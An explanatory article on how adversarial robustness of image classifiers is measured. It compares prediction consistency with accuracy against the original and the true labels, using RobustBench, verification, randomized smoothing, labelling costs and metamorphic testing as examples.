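# Why adversarial robustness is measured by consistency when the true labels of perturbed inputs are unknown

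## What a robustness test compares a prediction with

A machine-learning model is adversarially robust if it still answers correctly after someone has slightly changed its input. Researchers have studied robustness most in classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "cat" or "truck" for a photograph. The category the model outputs is its prediction, and the correct category is the input's true label. People usually supply the true labels of a test set in advance. Clean accuracy is the share of these test inputs that the model classifies correctly.

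A model with high clean accuracy can still fail on inputs very close to the ones it gets right. In 2013 the computer scientist Christian Szegedy and colleagues changed their neural networks' predictions by altering images too slightly for people to see a difference. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, 2023) reproduces one of their images, a school bus that the network classified as an ostrich after the change. Szegedy's group coined the term adversarial example for such an input.

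*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines an adversarial example as a modified test sample that "induces misclassification or misbehavior" of a model. It does not specify which label an evaluator should use to decide whether the model has misclassified the sample. This hardly matters for the school bus, since anyone can see that the changed picture still shows a bus. But an evaluation covers thousands of images, and a computer generates the changed versions. Normally nobody looks at them, so the only labels on file are those of the original images.

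### The perturbation ball, attacks and certificates

An evaluation starts with an ordinary test input x, called the centre, and a limit on how far x may change. Any input x' within that limit is a perturbed input. The set of all these inputs, including the centre, is the perturbation ball.

CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, shows how large such a ball is. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. The usual limit on this set is 8/255 in the l-infinity norm, which measures distance by the largest single change. The adversary may therefore move all 3,072 numbers up or down by as much as 8 at the same time, so a colour value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. Even if only whole numbers count, the ball around one image can hold 17 to the power of 3,072 different images, a number with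 3,780 digits.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, uses this limit for CIFAR-10 and half of it, 4/255, for the larger photographs of ImageNet. Both values come from earlier work, where researchers chose them with the intention that the true label would stay the same for every normal input in the set, but this was not a measured result. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) criticises the 8/255 limit on other grounds. It calls the setting unrealistically strong and reports that even simple detection algorithms recognise images attacked at this strength almost perfectly.

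Evaluators can't test every image in such a ball, so they run an attack, a program that searches the ball for a perturbed input on which the model fails. The best-known method, projected gradient descent, calculates which way to change each pixel value to make the model's output worse, takes a small step in that direction, moves any value outside the permitted range back to its edge, and repeats. RobustBench uses AutoAttack, a sequence of four attacks. Three use the model's gradients and one uses only its outputs. Each attack runs only on the images on which the earlier attacks failed.

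A successful attack proves that a failure exists, but an unsuccessful one doesn't rule failures out, because the search may have missed them. The share of inputs that survive an attack is therefore an upper bound on the model's robustness, and a better attack can lower it. The model at the top of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard when Croce and colleagues wrote had an accuracy of 92.23% on clean images and 66.58% under AutoAttack; its developers had added a further attack and measured 66.56%. RobustBench evaluations use all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, as *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) notes, so the difference is two images.

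A certificate is a mathematical proof that the prediction stays the same at every point of the ball, including points that no attack has tested. The proof can fail even where the model is stable, so certificates give a lower bound on robustness. Croce and colleagues left them out of their benchmark because this bound is often far too low. Computing the exact robustness is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, which makes it impractical for large models.

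Some evaluators draw perturbed inputs at random and report how often the model fails, instead of searching the ball for the worst point. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019) recommend this in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* for cases without an adversary, such as noise from medical scanners. With either method, the evaluator must still decide what the prediction at x' should match.

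### Prediction change, corrupted instance and error region

Write h for the classifier and c for the function that returns the true label. The prediction at the perturbed input is then h(x'), and there are three things to compare it with: the prediction at the centre h(x), the true label of the centre c(x), and the true label of the perturbed input itself c(x'). Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found all three in the literature and gave each a name. For each they define a risk, the probability that a randomly drawn x has at least one failure within distance r:

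- Prediction-change (PC) risk = Pr[ some x' within distance r of x has h(x') ≠ h(x) ]
- Corrupted-instance (CI) risk = Pr[ some x' within distance r of x has h(x') ≠ c(x) ]
- Error-region (ER) risk = Pr[ some x' within distance r of x has h(x') ≠ c(x') ]

Subtracting each risk from 1 gives a score. For the prediction-change risk, that score is consistency, the share of inputs for which the prediction stays the same under every allowed perturbation. Measuring consistency requires the model and a set of inputs, but no labels.

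One minus the corrupted-instance risk is inherited-label accuracy, which papers usually call robust accuracy. The name "corrupted instance" reflects the idea that x' is a damaged copy of x and that the classifier should recover the label of x. The evaluator needs c(x), which comes with the test set, and applies it to every point of the ball without checking that it is still correct there.

The error region is the set of inputs on which h and c disagree, and the adversary wins by moving x into it. True-label accuracy is one minus the error-region risk. Diochnos and colleagues compare predictions with true labels by default because only then is every counted failure a wrong answer to the input the model received. This comparison also requires the most information, since the evaluator must know the true label of every input the search reaches. Wang and colleagues call it typically not measurable.

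Learning theorists use a second set of names for these comparisons. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) uses "exact in the ball" for the error-region comparison and "constant in the ball" for the corrupted-instance one. "Constant in the ball" is easy to misread as prediction change, because it seems to require only that the prediction stay constant, but the formula compares h(x') with c(x). The ball includes its centre x, so a model that matches c(x) throughout the ball must be right at x and give the same answer at every other point. Inherited-label accuracy can therefore never exceed either consistency or clean accuracy.

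In *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, Liu (2026) warns that mixing up these definitions can produce results that only seem contradictory. She also separates relevant perturbations, which change the input's true class, from irrelevant ones, which don't. If every perturbation in the ball is irrelevant, an assumption known as label preservation, the corrupted-instance and error-region comparisons give the same result. If the model also classifies every centre correctly, the prediction-change comparison gives that result too.

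Two extreme cases show how the risks differ. When the ball contains only its centre, prediction-change risk is zero for every model because each prediction is compared only with itself, while the other two risks equal the ordinary error rate. A classifier that answers "cat" to every picture has 100% consistency at any radius. Wang and colleagues object to prediction change because a network that always gives the same incorrect answer satisfies it.

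The opposite extreme is a classifier that makes no mistakes anywhere, so that h and c are the same function. Its error-region risk is zero by definition, but the other two risks can still be high. Gourdeau and colleagues give an example in which the corrupted-instance risk is 1, the maximum. The inputs are strings of zeros and ones, distance is the number of positions in which two strings differ, and the true label depends on whether the number of ones is odd or even. Flipping any single bit changes the true label, and the perfect classifier changes its answer to match. An evaluator who compares that answer with c(x) therefore records a failure around every input. Comparing it with h(x) gives the same result because h(x) and c(x) are equal.

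Small changes are less likely to alter the true label of a photograph, though this depends on the dataset. In her thesis, Gourdeau contrasts the "boat" and "dog" classes of CIFAR-10, which are well separated, with the handwritten digits of MNIST, where a three could easily become an eight.

Some authors have tried to avoid this problem by adding conditions on x'. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) counts a perturbation as adversarial only if it leaves the true label unchanged. If the model already misclassifies the original input, the zero perturbation counts too. Diochnos and colleagues describe another variant, in which x' is adversarial only if h(x') differs from both c(x) and c(x'). Both variants avoid penalising the perfect classifier, but they also let a model keep its old prediction without penalty after the true label has changed. The evaluator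 still has to know c(x') to apply either one.

### The three scores on 1,000 inputs

In this invented example, an evaluator tests a classifier on 1,000 inputs and knows everything about the ball around each one. The model classifies 900 of the inputs correctly, so its clean accuracy is 90%. For 720 of these 900, the prediction stays the same throughout the ball, and for the other 180 it changes somewhere. Of the 100 inputs the model misclassifies, 60 are stable errors, meaning that the wrong prediction stays the same throughout the ball.

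Consistency counts all stable inputs, whether their predictions are right or wrong, which gives 720 + 60 = 780, or 78%. Inherited-label accuracy excludes the 60 stable errors, which leaves 720, or 72%. Neither calculation uses the true labels of the perturbed inputs.

Suppose the true label changes somewhere in the ball for 40 of the 720 stable correct inputs. The model is wrong there because it keeps its old prediction. Neither consistency nor inherited-label accuracy detects this error, which is called excessive invariance. Suppose the true label also changes around 10 of the 180 unstable correct inputs, and the model's prediction changes to match it at exactly the same points. The model is then right everywhere in these 10 balls, but consistency and inherited-label accuracy both count the 10 inputs as failures. True-label accuracy is 720 − 40 + 10 = 690 inputs, or 69%.

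| Inputs | Number | Consistency | Inherited-label accuracy | True-label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right at the centre, prediction stable, truth stable | 680 | pass | pass | pass |
| Right at the centre, prediction stable, truth changes | 40 | pass | pass | fail |
| Right at the centre, prediction changes exactly with the truth | 10 | fail | fail | pass |
| Right at the centre, prediction changes in some other way | 170 | fail | fail | fail |
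| Wrong at the centre, prediction stable | 60 | pass | fail | fail |
| Wrong at the centre, prediction changes | 40 | fail | fail | fail |
| Total passed | 1,000 tested | 780 | 720 | 690 |

The gap between 72% and 69% understates how often the measures differ. Inherited-label accuracy and true-label accuracy differ on 50 inputs, 40 in one direction and 10 in the other, so the differences partly cancel out. Consistency and true-label accuracy differ on 110. These counts matter to an evaluator who wants to know which inputs are safe, and not only how many.

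For the 40 inputs in the last group, the model is wrong at the centre and its prediction changes nearby, perhaps to the correct answer. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) raises this case and asks whether the original input should then count as an adversarial example for its correctly classified neighbour. All three scores count these inputs as failures. Consistency does so because the prediction changes, and the two accuracies do so because the model is wrong at the centre, which belongs to the ball.

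In a real evaluation, nobody knows the model's prediction at every point in the ball, so attacks and certificates are used to bound inherited-label accuracy. If an attack misses 20 of the 180 unstable correct inputs, the evaluator reports an accuracy of 74% instead of 72%. If a certificate succeeds for only 600 of the 720 stable inputs, it guarantees 60%. The correct value of 72% must lie between these bounds, but true-label accuracy can fall outside them. If the true label changed within the balls around 150 of the 720 stable inputs instead of 40, true-label accuracy would be 58%, below the certified 60%, and the proof would still be valid.

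## Which comparison published studies make

*Get Global Guarantees* points out that researchers have never agreed on a single measure of robustness. They publish the results of several different procedures as "robustness". A reader can tell which comparison a procedure makes from the label that the prediction at x' has to match and from how the evaluator counts unperturbed inputs that the model misclassifies.

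### RobustBench and AutoAttack

RobustBench publishes inherited-label accuracy: Croce and colleagues compare every prediction in the ball with the dataset's label for the original image.

To evaluate a CIFAR-10 model, the program first runs it on the 10,000 unchanged test images to get the clean accuracy. It counts every misclassified image as a failure and does not attack it. AutoAttack's four attacks then search around each remaining image for a version that the model assigns to any class other than c(x). The robust accuracy is the number of correctly classified images for which no attack succeeds, divided by 10,000.

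The inherited label also steers the search. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoAttack together with a new formula for measuring how close an attack is to success. A classifier gives every class a score, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest one. If y is the dataset's label, the difference of logits ratio (DLR) is

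DLR = −(score of y − highest score among the other classes) / (highest score − third-highest score)

Suppose the model scores a picture of a cat 5 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 1 for "deer". The ratio is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. The attack changes the pixels to raise this value. If the scores become 3 for "cat", 4 for "dog" and 1 for "deer", the ratio is −(3 − 4)/(4 − 1) = 0.33. A positive value means the model no longer predicts "cat", so the attack has succeeded. AutoAttack uses a variant that tries nine wrong classes in turn, which covers all of them on CIFAR-10. No part of the calculation depends on what the perturbed picture shows.

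Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 changes no prediction, but it can reduce the gradients of the more common cross-entropy loss to zero, so an attack that relies on them has no direction to follow. The division in the DLR formula prevents this by cancelling out the factor.

Published values can be far too high when the search for adversarial examples is weak. In its original paper, the k-Winners-Take-All defence had a robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%, and Croce and colleagues reduced it to 7.40% by running one of AutoAttack's four attacks with 30 restarts instead of one. RobustBench therefore lists both the AutoAttack result and the lowest result from any known evaluation for each model, and ranks the models by the lowest result.

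As of April 2, 2026, the best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench at the 8/255 limit was a WideResNet-94-16 that Bartoldson and colleagues presented in 2024, with a robust accuracy of 73.71% and a clean accuracy of 93.68%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first in June. MeanSparse, in second place, has a higher AutoAttack accuracy, 75.28%, but another attack reduced it to 73.10%. Bunzel (2026) uses the AutoAttack figures in *VanillaBench* and so names MeanSparse as the most robust model.

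The top model's score means that, out of 10,000 images, it classifies 7,371 correctly even under attack, classifies 1,997 correctly until an attack succeeds, and misclassifies 632 before any attack. That last group makes up about a quarter of its failures. The share is larger on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The best model there had a clean accuracy of 75.22% and a robust accuracy of 42.66% on RobustBench as of April 3, 2026, so images misclassified before any attack account for 43% of its failures.

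The top CIFAR-10 model's prediction changes on the 1,997 successfully attacked images, so its consistency can't exceed 80.03%. It would reach that value only if every other prediction were stable, including the 632 wrong ones. AutoAttack doesn't search around those 632 images, so the leaderboard results don't show whether the model reaches 80.03%.

Researchers who use the RobustBench method don't always follow it in full. To save computation, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* used a fixed quarter of the test images and three attacks instead of four. Its accuracies were about 0.5% higher than the leaderboard's for the same models.

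RobustBench has a separate leaderboard for common corruptions, which imitate changes that happen to images without an adversary. The score is the model's accuracy on the corrupted images, averaged over types and strengths of corruption. The labels again come from the original images, but here the evaluator doesn't check whether the model classifies those originals correctly. If a model misclassifies a clean photograph but classifies a blurred copy correctly, the blurred copy counts as a success.

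### Formal verification of local robustness

Formal verification often starts from the model's own prediction. Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, call a classifier locally robust at an input x if

h(x') = h(x) for every x' with ‖x' − x‖ ≤ ε

where ε is the radius of the ball. This is the condition for consistency at one input.

A verification tool translates the network and the ball into a set of constraints and searches for a point that meets them all and has a different prediction from the centre. The tool finds such a counterexample, proves that none exists, or runs out of time. *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (Bastani et al., 2016) writes out the constraints for networks of ReLU units, which pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Each unit becomes an either-or condition, so the number of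 possible combinations doubles with every unit. Bastani and colleagues therefore search only the region around the centre in which every unit's input stays on the same side of zero as at the centre. This is much faster, but it can miss counterexamples outside the region.

Izza and Marques-Silva illustrate the definition with a classifier that takes a single number as input. In its training data, 0.0, 0.3 and 0.4 belong to class 0, while 0.7 and 1.0 belong to class 1. The model switches from class 0 to class 1 at about 0.695 and classifies all five points correctly. With ε = 0.1, the ball around 0.7 runs from 0.6 to 0.8. The model isn't locally robust there, because it predicts class 0 at 0.65. But the training data don't show where between 0.4 and 0.7 the true class changes. If it changes at 0.69, the prediction at 0.65 is correct, and the verifier's counterexample to consistency is not an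 error.

A classifier of this kind that predicts both classes can't be locally robust everywhere, because its prediction has to change somewhere along the line, and inputs next to that point are not robust. This is one reason Izza and Marques-Silva consider efforts to certify a model's robustness futile.

Verifiers therefore work on a chosen list of inputs, which may include some that the network misclassifies. In VNN-COMP, a competition for neural-network verification tools held since 2020, each benchmark has its own inputs. If a benchmark's designer admits only images that the network classifies correctly, h(x) equals c(x), and a proof of local robustness also shows that the network gives the inherited label to every perturbed input in the region. If the designer also admits misclassified images, a tool can succeed by proving that the network gives the same wrong answer throughout the region.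 This selection rule is the first thing to check when reading a verification result.

In the previous section's example with 1,000 inputs, a perfect verifier would prove stability for 720 of the 900 correctly classified centres, or 80%. On all 1,000 inputs, it would do so for 780, or 78%. The network's inherited-label accuracy is 72% in both cases.

### Randomized smoothing and certified accuracy

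Since exact verification is impractical for large networks, some researchers use randomized smoothing, which Croce and Hein list among the provable defences. It gives a guarantee for a modified classifier. To classify x, the evaluator adds random Gaussian noise to it many times, runs the network on every noisy copy and takes the most common class. Let p be the probability of that class and σ the standard deviation of the noise. If p is above one half, the most common class stays the same within the distance

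R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

of x. Distance here is the ordinary Euclidean one, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and R is 0.32. If p rises to 0.99, R rises to 0.58.

The formula comes from a worst-case argument. Moving the centre by a distance d moves all the noisy copies with it, and some may then fall into a different class. In the worst case, the probability of the original class drops from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which stays above one half as long as d is smaller than σ · Φ⁻¹(p). Because p isn't known exactly, the evaluator estimates a lower bound for it from the samples, and the certificate holds at a chosen level of confidence.

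This argument doesn't use the true label. A smoothed classifier that labels a school bus an ostrich in 99% of the noisy copies gets the same radius, 0.58, as one that labels it a bus in 99% of them. Izza and Marques-Silva quote a definition of certified robustness that likewise requires only that the prediction be "constant within some set around" the input.

Researchers use the label when they summarise the certificates for a test set. Certified accuracy at a radius r is the share of all test inputs for which the certified radius is at least r and the predicted class equals c(x). A misclassified input counts as a failure, however large its certified radius. For certificates that involve no random sampling, *Get Global Guarantees* likewise requires the certified condition to imply a correct prediction at the centre as well as the absence of adversarial examples.

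In the 1,000-input example, a certificate succeeded for 600 of the 720 stable correct inputs. Suppose it also succeeds for 45 of the 60 stable errors. Then 64.5% of the inputs have a certificate, but certified accuracy is 60%. The first figure is a lower bound on consistency, and the second is a lower bound on inherited-label accuracy.

Smoothed classifiers don't appear on the RobustBench leaderboard. Croce and colleagues exclude randomized models partly because the models' outputs for the same input can vary between runs, so robust accuracy would need a different definition.

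### Attack success rates, distances and flip rates

An attack success rate is the share of inputs on which an attack makes the model fail, so it depends on which inputs the evaluator includes. Croce and Hein define an adversarial example only at a point that the model classifies correctly. In the 1,000-input example, an evaluator who follows them leaves out the 100 misclassified centres and reports 180 of 900, or 20%. One who includes every input without inherited-label robustness counts those centres as failures and reports 280 of 1,000, or 28%. One who ignores the labels and counts changed predictions finds 180 around correct centres and 40 around misclassified ones, for a total of 220 of 1,000, or 22%.

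The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. Suppose a second model classifies 800 of the 1,000 inputs correctly and the attack succeeds on 144 of them. Its attack success rate is 18%, which is better than the first model's 20%. But only 656 inputs remain correctly classified, so its robust accuracy is 65.6%, which is worse than the first model's 72%. In the RobustBench figures, the top CIFAR-10 model has an attack success rate of 21.3% among correctly classified images and a failure rate of 26.29% among all images.

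*Get Global Guarantees* defines the opposite quantity, the attack failure rate, by requiring that the attack return no input with h(x') ≠ c(x). It doesn't require the model to classify the original input x correctly. An attack that starts from a misclassified image may by accident return a version that the model classifies correctly, which counts as a failed attack and so in the model's favour. The paper's definition of adversarial accuracy excludes such cases by adding the condition h(x) = c(x).

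Other studies measure how far an input has to move before the prediction changes. Bastani and colleagues define pointwise robustness as the smallest l-infinity distance at which the classifier stops being robust around x. From this they derive two statistics for a chosen limit ε:

- Adversarial frequency is the share of inputs whose pointwise robustness is at most ε.
- Adversarial severity is the average pointwise robustness of those inputs. A smaller value is worse, because less change is enough to alter the prediction.

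Both statistics use h(x) as the reference and treat misclassified centres like any other input. Bastani and colleagues write that adversarial frequency corresponds to the accuracy that earlier papers reported on adversarial examples. The correspondence is exact only when the model classifies every centre correctly. In the 1,000-input example, adversarial frequency is 22%, while the failure rate against the inherited labels is 28%.

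Misclassified unperturbed images can also raise or lower the average distance, depending on how the evaluator counts them. Suppose a model classifies four images correctly and changes its predictions at distances of 4, 6, 8 and 10 pixel levels. It misclassifies a fifth image and changes that prediction at a distance of 12. The average is 7 if the evaluator leaves out the fifth image, 8 if the evaluator includes the distance at which its prediction changes, and 5.6 if the evaluator gives it a distance of zero because the model has already misclassified it.

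The flip rate comes closest to measuring consistency alone. ImageNet-P is a collection of short sequences in which an ImageNet photograph changes slightly from frame to frame. The evaluator runs the model on every frame and counts how often the prediction differs between the frames being compared. If it differs in 3 of 30 comparisons, the flip rate is 10%. The calculation requires no labels, so a model that classifies every frame of a bus sequence as "ostrich" has a flip rate of zero.

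### Whether most studies measure only consistency

The claim that most robustness studies measure only consistency can mean two things. Strictly, it means that these studies compare predictions only with each other and use no labels. More broadly, it means that they never establish the true labels of the perturbed inputs, even if they use the labels of the original inputs.

| Procedure | Reference for the prediction at x' | Input wrong at the centre | Published number |
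|---|---|---|---|
| RobustBench with AutoAttack | c(x) | counts as a failure | share of all inputs that survive |
| RobustBench, common corruptions | c(x) | no check | average accuracy on corrupted images |
| Verification of local robustness | h(x) | depends on the choice of inputs | inputs with a proof of stability |
| Certified accuracy | c(x) | counts as a failure | share of all inputs certified and correct |
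| Attack success rate | usually c(x) | excluded or counted as a failure | share of inputs on which the attack succeeds |
| Adversarial frequency and severity | h(x) | same treatment as any other input | share of unstable inputs, average distance |
| Flip rate | prediction on another frame | same treatment as any other input | share of comparisons with a change |

Strictly speaking, the claim that robustness is measured by consistency is wrong about the leading image benchmarks. RobustBench requires the dataset's labels and uses the same measure that developers of defences report. Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to test over 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, they found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the difference was more than 10%. Six years later, Bunzel writes that papers on robust models still report clean accuracy and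 accuracy under a standardised attack.

These two sources aren't enough to estimate a percentage for the whole field. Croce and Hein chose defences from leading conferences, and Bunzel's 186 models all come from RobustBench, which scores every entry the same way. Neither sample covers verification or text classifiers. Croce and colleagues cite a count of more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples, so even 186 models would be a small, unrepresentative part of the literature.

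Some papers define robustness in one way and measure it in another, so a reader who looks only at the definition can misjudge which comparison the study makes. In *NCCR*, Shi (2025) calls a network robust if it classifies every perturbed image in the ball the same way as the original, which is consistency, but the experiments report accuracy against the dataset's labels. On CIFAR-10, a normally trained model scores 95.01% on clean images and 0% under projected gradient descent, while a model trained on adversarial examples scores 87.14% on clean images and 47.32% under the attack. Shi also proposes a measure that uses no labels, which is how much the outputs of a network's neurons change when random noise is added to an image.

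In the wider sense, the claim describes every procedure in the table, because an evaluator can carry out all of them without asking anyone what a perturbed image shows. Researchers instead assume that small perturbations preserve the label, but they disagree on the radius within which this holds. Bastani and colleagues wanted perturbations too small to affect how people classify an image, and for their CIFAR-10 experiments they set the limit at 20/255, two and a half times the limit that RobustBench uses for the same dataset.

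## Why the true labels of perturbed inputs are seldom used

An evaluator who doubts that a perturbation preserves the label could ask people what the perturbed input shows, but this rarely happens. Wang and colleagues call the error-region comparison "typically not measurable, since we usually will not have labels for perturbed points", and they use the original input's label instead. They don't explain in that sentence why the labels are missing. Sometimes nobody has paid to collect them, but more money wouldn't help when the perturbed input has no correct label.

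### The size of the ball

A CIFAR-10 ball at the 8/255 limit contains up to 17^3072, or about 10^3780, images. Some balls are smaller because a colour value can't fall below 0 or rise above 255. Around a completely black image, each value has nine possible settings instead of 17, which still leaves about 10^2931 images. Eight billion people each labelling one image every five seconds since the beginning of the universe would have labelled fewer than 10^27.

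Nobody can label every input in a ball or run the model on all of them. Attacks and certificates don't need to run the model on every input because they can calculate with its weights. Nobody can calculate the true label of a photograph this way, since it depends on what people see. No program can calculate the smallest change that turns a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, or prove that the ball contains no picture of a dog.

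Labeling a random sample of perturbed images doesn't solve the problem. Suppose people label 300 randomly drawn images from one ball and every label matches the original image's label. The evaluator can then be 95% confident that the label changes in less than 1% of the ball. But 1% of the ball's 10^3780 images is 10^3778 images, and true-label accuracy requires the model to be right on all of them.

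The size of the ball therefore rules out an exact measurement of true-label accuracy. But it is a weak reason for having no labels at all, because an attack returns only one image for each input where it succeeds, and people can label that image.

### What the labels would cost

*Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019) gives a realistic idea of what human labels cost in a large project. Its dataset contains 511,400 human judgements of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, about 51 per image, collected through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each participant sorted 200 images into the ten classes in about 15 minutes and earned $1.50. Each judgement therefore took 4.5 seconds and cost 0.75 cents, excluding Amazon's fees and the researchers' own time.

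The table applies these rates to perturbed images, with five annotators per image.

| Images to label | Judgements | Pay | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 1,997 successful attacks on the top CIFAR-10 model | 9,985 | $75 | 12 hours |
| The final attacked image for each of 10,000 test images | 50,000 | $375 | 63 hours |
| Every candidate of a 100-step attack on 10,000 test images | 5,000,000 | $37,500 | 6,250 hours |

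For a single model, $375 is cheap, and 50,000 judgements are only a tenth of what the 2019 project collected. The cost becomes a serious obstacle when evaluators compare many models. People labelled the original test images once, and those labels serve every model. But an attack computes its images from the weaknesses of one model, so each model gets different images, which need new labels. A stronger attack on the same model needs new labels too. For the 186 RobustBench models that Bunzel studied, labelling the final images alone would take 9.3 million judgements and cost about $70,000.

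The common-corruptions leaderboard could avoid labeling images separately for each model. Blur and noise don't depend on the model, so evaluators can give every model the same corrupted images and use one set of labels.

Labelling only the 1,997 successful attacks, the cheapest option in the table, would show how many of the counted failures are real errors. It would not reveal excessive invariance, the other half of the problem, because the attack searches only for changed predictions. Even the 5 million judgements would cover only the images the attack passed through on its way to another class. A search for excessive invariance would need the annotators' answers at each step before it could choose the next.

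Test developers have looked for ways to have people label fewer inputs. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) describes one of them, DeepGini, which ranks unlabelled inputs by how evenly the model spreads its probabilities over the classes. People label the inputs with the most even spread first, on the assumption that the model is most likely to misclassify those. This helps find ordinary errors near a decision boundary. But if a model still gives its old prediction with high confidence after the true label has changed, the input ranks near the bottom of the list and won't be labelled if people label only a few inputs.

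### Inputs without a correct label

More judgements don't help when people disagree about what an image shows, and people disagree about some CIFAR-10 images even before they are perturbed. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) uses the judgements from the 2019 project to give each test image an uncertainty score. The high-scoring images include some that people find hard to recognise and a few that appear to be mislabelled in the dataset. For those few, the label that perturbed versions inherit is apparently wrong even for the original image.

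The definition of true-label accuracy assumes that c returns exactly one label for every input. When annotators disagree about a perturbed image, the same model's score depends on how the evaluator handles the disagreement. Suppose three of five annotators see a cat, two see a dog, and the model predicts "dog". The model fails if the evaluator uses the majority label, but earns 0.4 points if the evaluator gives credit in proportion to the votes. An evaluator who accepts only unanimous labels would exclude the image from the test.

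*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes a contest in which models had to tell birds from bicycles. The people who labelled the images could also answer "ambiguous / not obvious", and the organisers kept an image only if the labellers all labelled it an obvious bird or all labelled it an obvious bicycle. This rule gives clean labels, but it would distort a measurement of true-label accuracy. A picture that changes gradually from a cat into a dog passes through a stage where people disagree, so the rule would discard many of the images near the point where c(x') stops matching c(x).

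Other perturbed inputs have no correct label among those the task offers. A scribble halfway between a 3 and an 8 may not be a digit, and CIFAR-10 has no class for a picture that shows none of its ten objects. The participants in the 2019 project had to click one of the ten classes, so a click on "frog" could mean either "probably a frog" or "nothing I recognise". Diochnos and colleagues mention images confusing enough that a person with little time might reasonably answer "I do not know", and they cite older work in learning theory that allows this answer. Some questions people ask language models have no known answer even in their original wording.

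Spending more on labeling cannot settle the true label of an ambiguous image, which is the strongest objection in principle to measuring true-label accuracy. How much this matters in practice depends on how often ambiguous images occur within the chosen radius, which evaluators can check by showing attacked images to people.

### Systems without labels at the centre

When only c(x') is missing, evaluators don't have to measure consistency, because the test set still includes c(x) and they can report inherited-label accuracy, as RobustBench does. Once a system is in use, c(x) is usually missing too.

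*Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (Scher and Trügler, 2022) gives the example of an insurance company whose model decides which applicants are eligible for a product. It can be hard to tell whether a particular rejection was correct, but the company can check whether the model would have rejected the same applicant if the data had been slightly different, and it can pass unstable cases to a human.

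*Metamorphic Evidence as a Runtime Reliability Signal for Small Language Models* (Jung and Chang, 2026) studies language models that run on local machines, where no larger model is available to check the answers. The system has the question and its own output but not the correct answer, so it can make only one of the three comparisons, the one between h(x') and h(x).

The lack of labels for unperturbed inputs is a strong reason to monitor consistency in a running system, but it doesn't justify reporting consistency alone on CIFAR-10, where every test image has a label.

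### The oracle problem

Software testers faced the same difficulty long before anyone studied adversarial examples. In 1978, William Howden introduced the term "test oracle" for a procedure that decides whether a program's behaviour is correct. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, explains that programs can generate test inputs automatically, but a person must check the outputs if no specification or automatic check exists.

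*An innovative approach for testing bioinformatics programs using metamorphic testing* (Chen, Ho and colleagues, 2009) distinguishes two forms of the problem. Either no oracle exists, or determining the correct output is possible in theory but too difficult in practice. A perturbed image whose label people can't agree on is an example of the first form, and an attack that needs 5 million judgements is an example of the second.

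Barr and colleagues also quote the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker on "non-testable" programs, which people write to find an answer they don't yet have. A classifier in daily use is often such a program, since its owner installed it to avoid labelling the inputs by hand.

### Metamorphic testing

*Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed a way to find errors without an oracle. The tester runs the program on one input, changes the input in a way whose effect on the correct output is known, and runs the program again. If the two outputs aren't related as expected, the program has a fault. The expected relation is called a metamorphic relation.

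Their best-known example is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network of roads. In a large network nobody can check the answer by hand, because there are too many possible paths. But if all roads run both ways, the shortest distance from x to y must equal the shortest distance from y to x:

d(x, y) = d(y, x)

If w is a point on the path that the program returned, the two parts must also add up to the whole:

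d(x, y) = d(x, w) + d(w, y)

Chen and colleagues planted an error in such a program so that it overwrote a distance without checking whether the new value was smaller. For one network, it returned a distance of 34 from c to a. The mistake isn't apparent from that number alone, but running the program from a to c and over the two parts of the path exposes it.

The method also finds faults that nobody planted. In 2009, Chen, Ho and their co-authors tested GNLab, a program that simulates how genes influence each other. Each connection between genes has a weight from −1 to 1, and a weight of zero should mean no influence. Adding a zero-weight connection should not change the output, but it did so for random, yeast and bacterial networks. The developer had set a parameter K to 2000 − 1950|w|, where w is the weight, so a zero weight gave K = 2000, which still allows a weak influence. The testers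 found the fault without knowing the correct output for any of the networks.

A consistency test applies the same method to a classifier. The metamorphic relation is h(x') = h(x), which follows from the assumption that c(x') = c(x). If the assumption holds and the model labels x "cat" and x' "dog", at least one label is wrong, but the test doesn't show which. The model may have misclassified the original image, the perturbed image or, if the picture shows a deer, both.

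If a perturbation preserves the true label, two equal predictions are either both right or both wrong, and the test doesn't distinguish these cases. For example, a shortest-path program that returns 0 for every pair of points satisfies both equations above.

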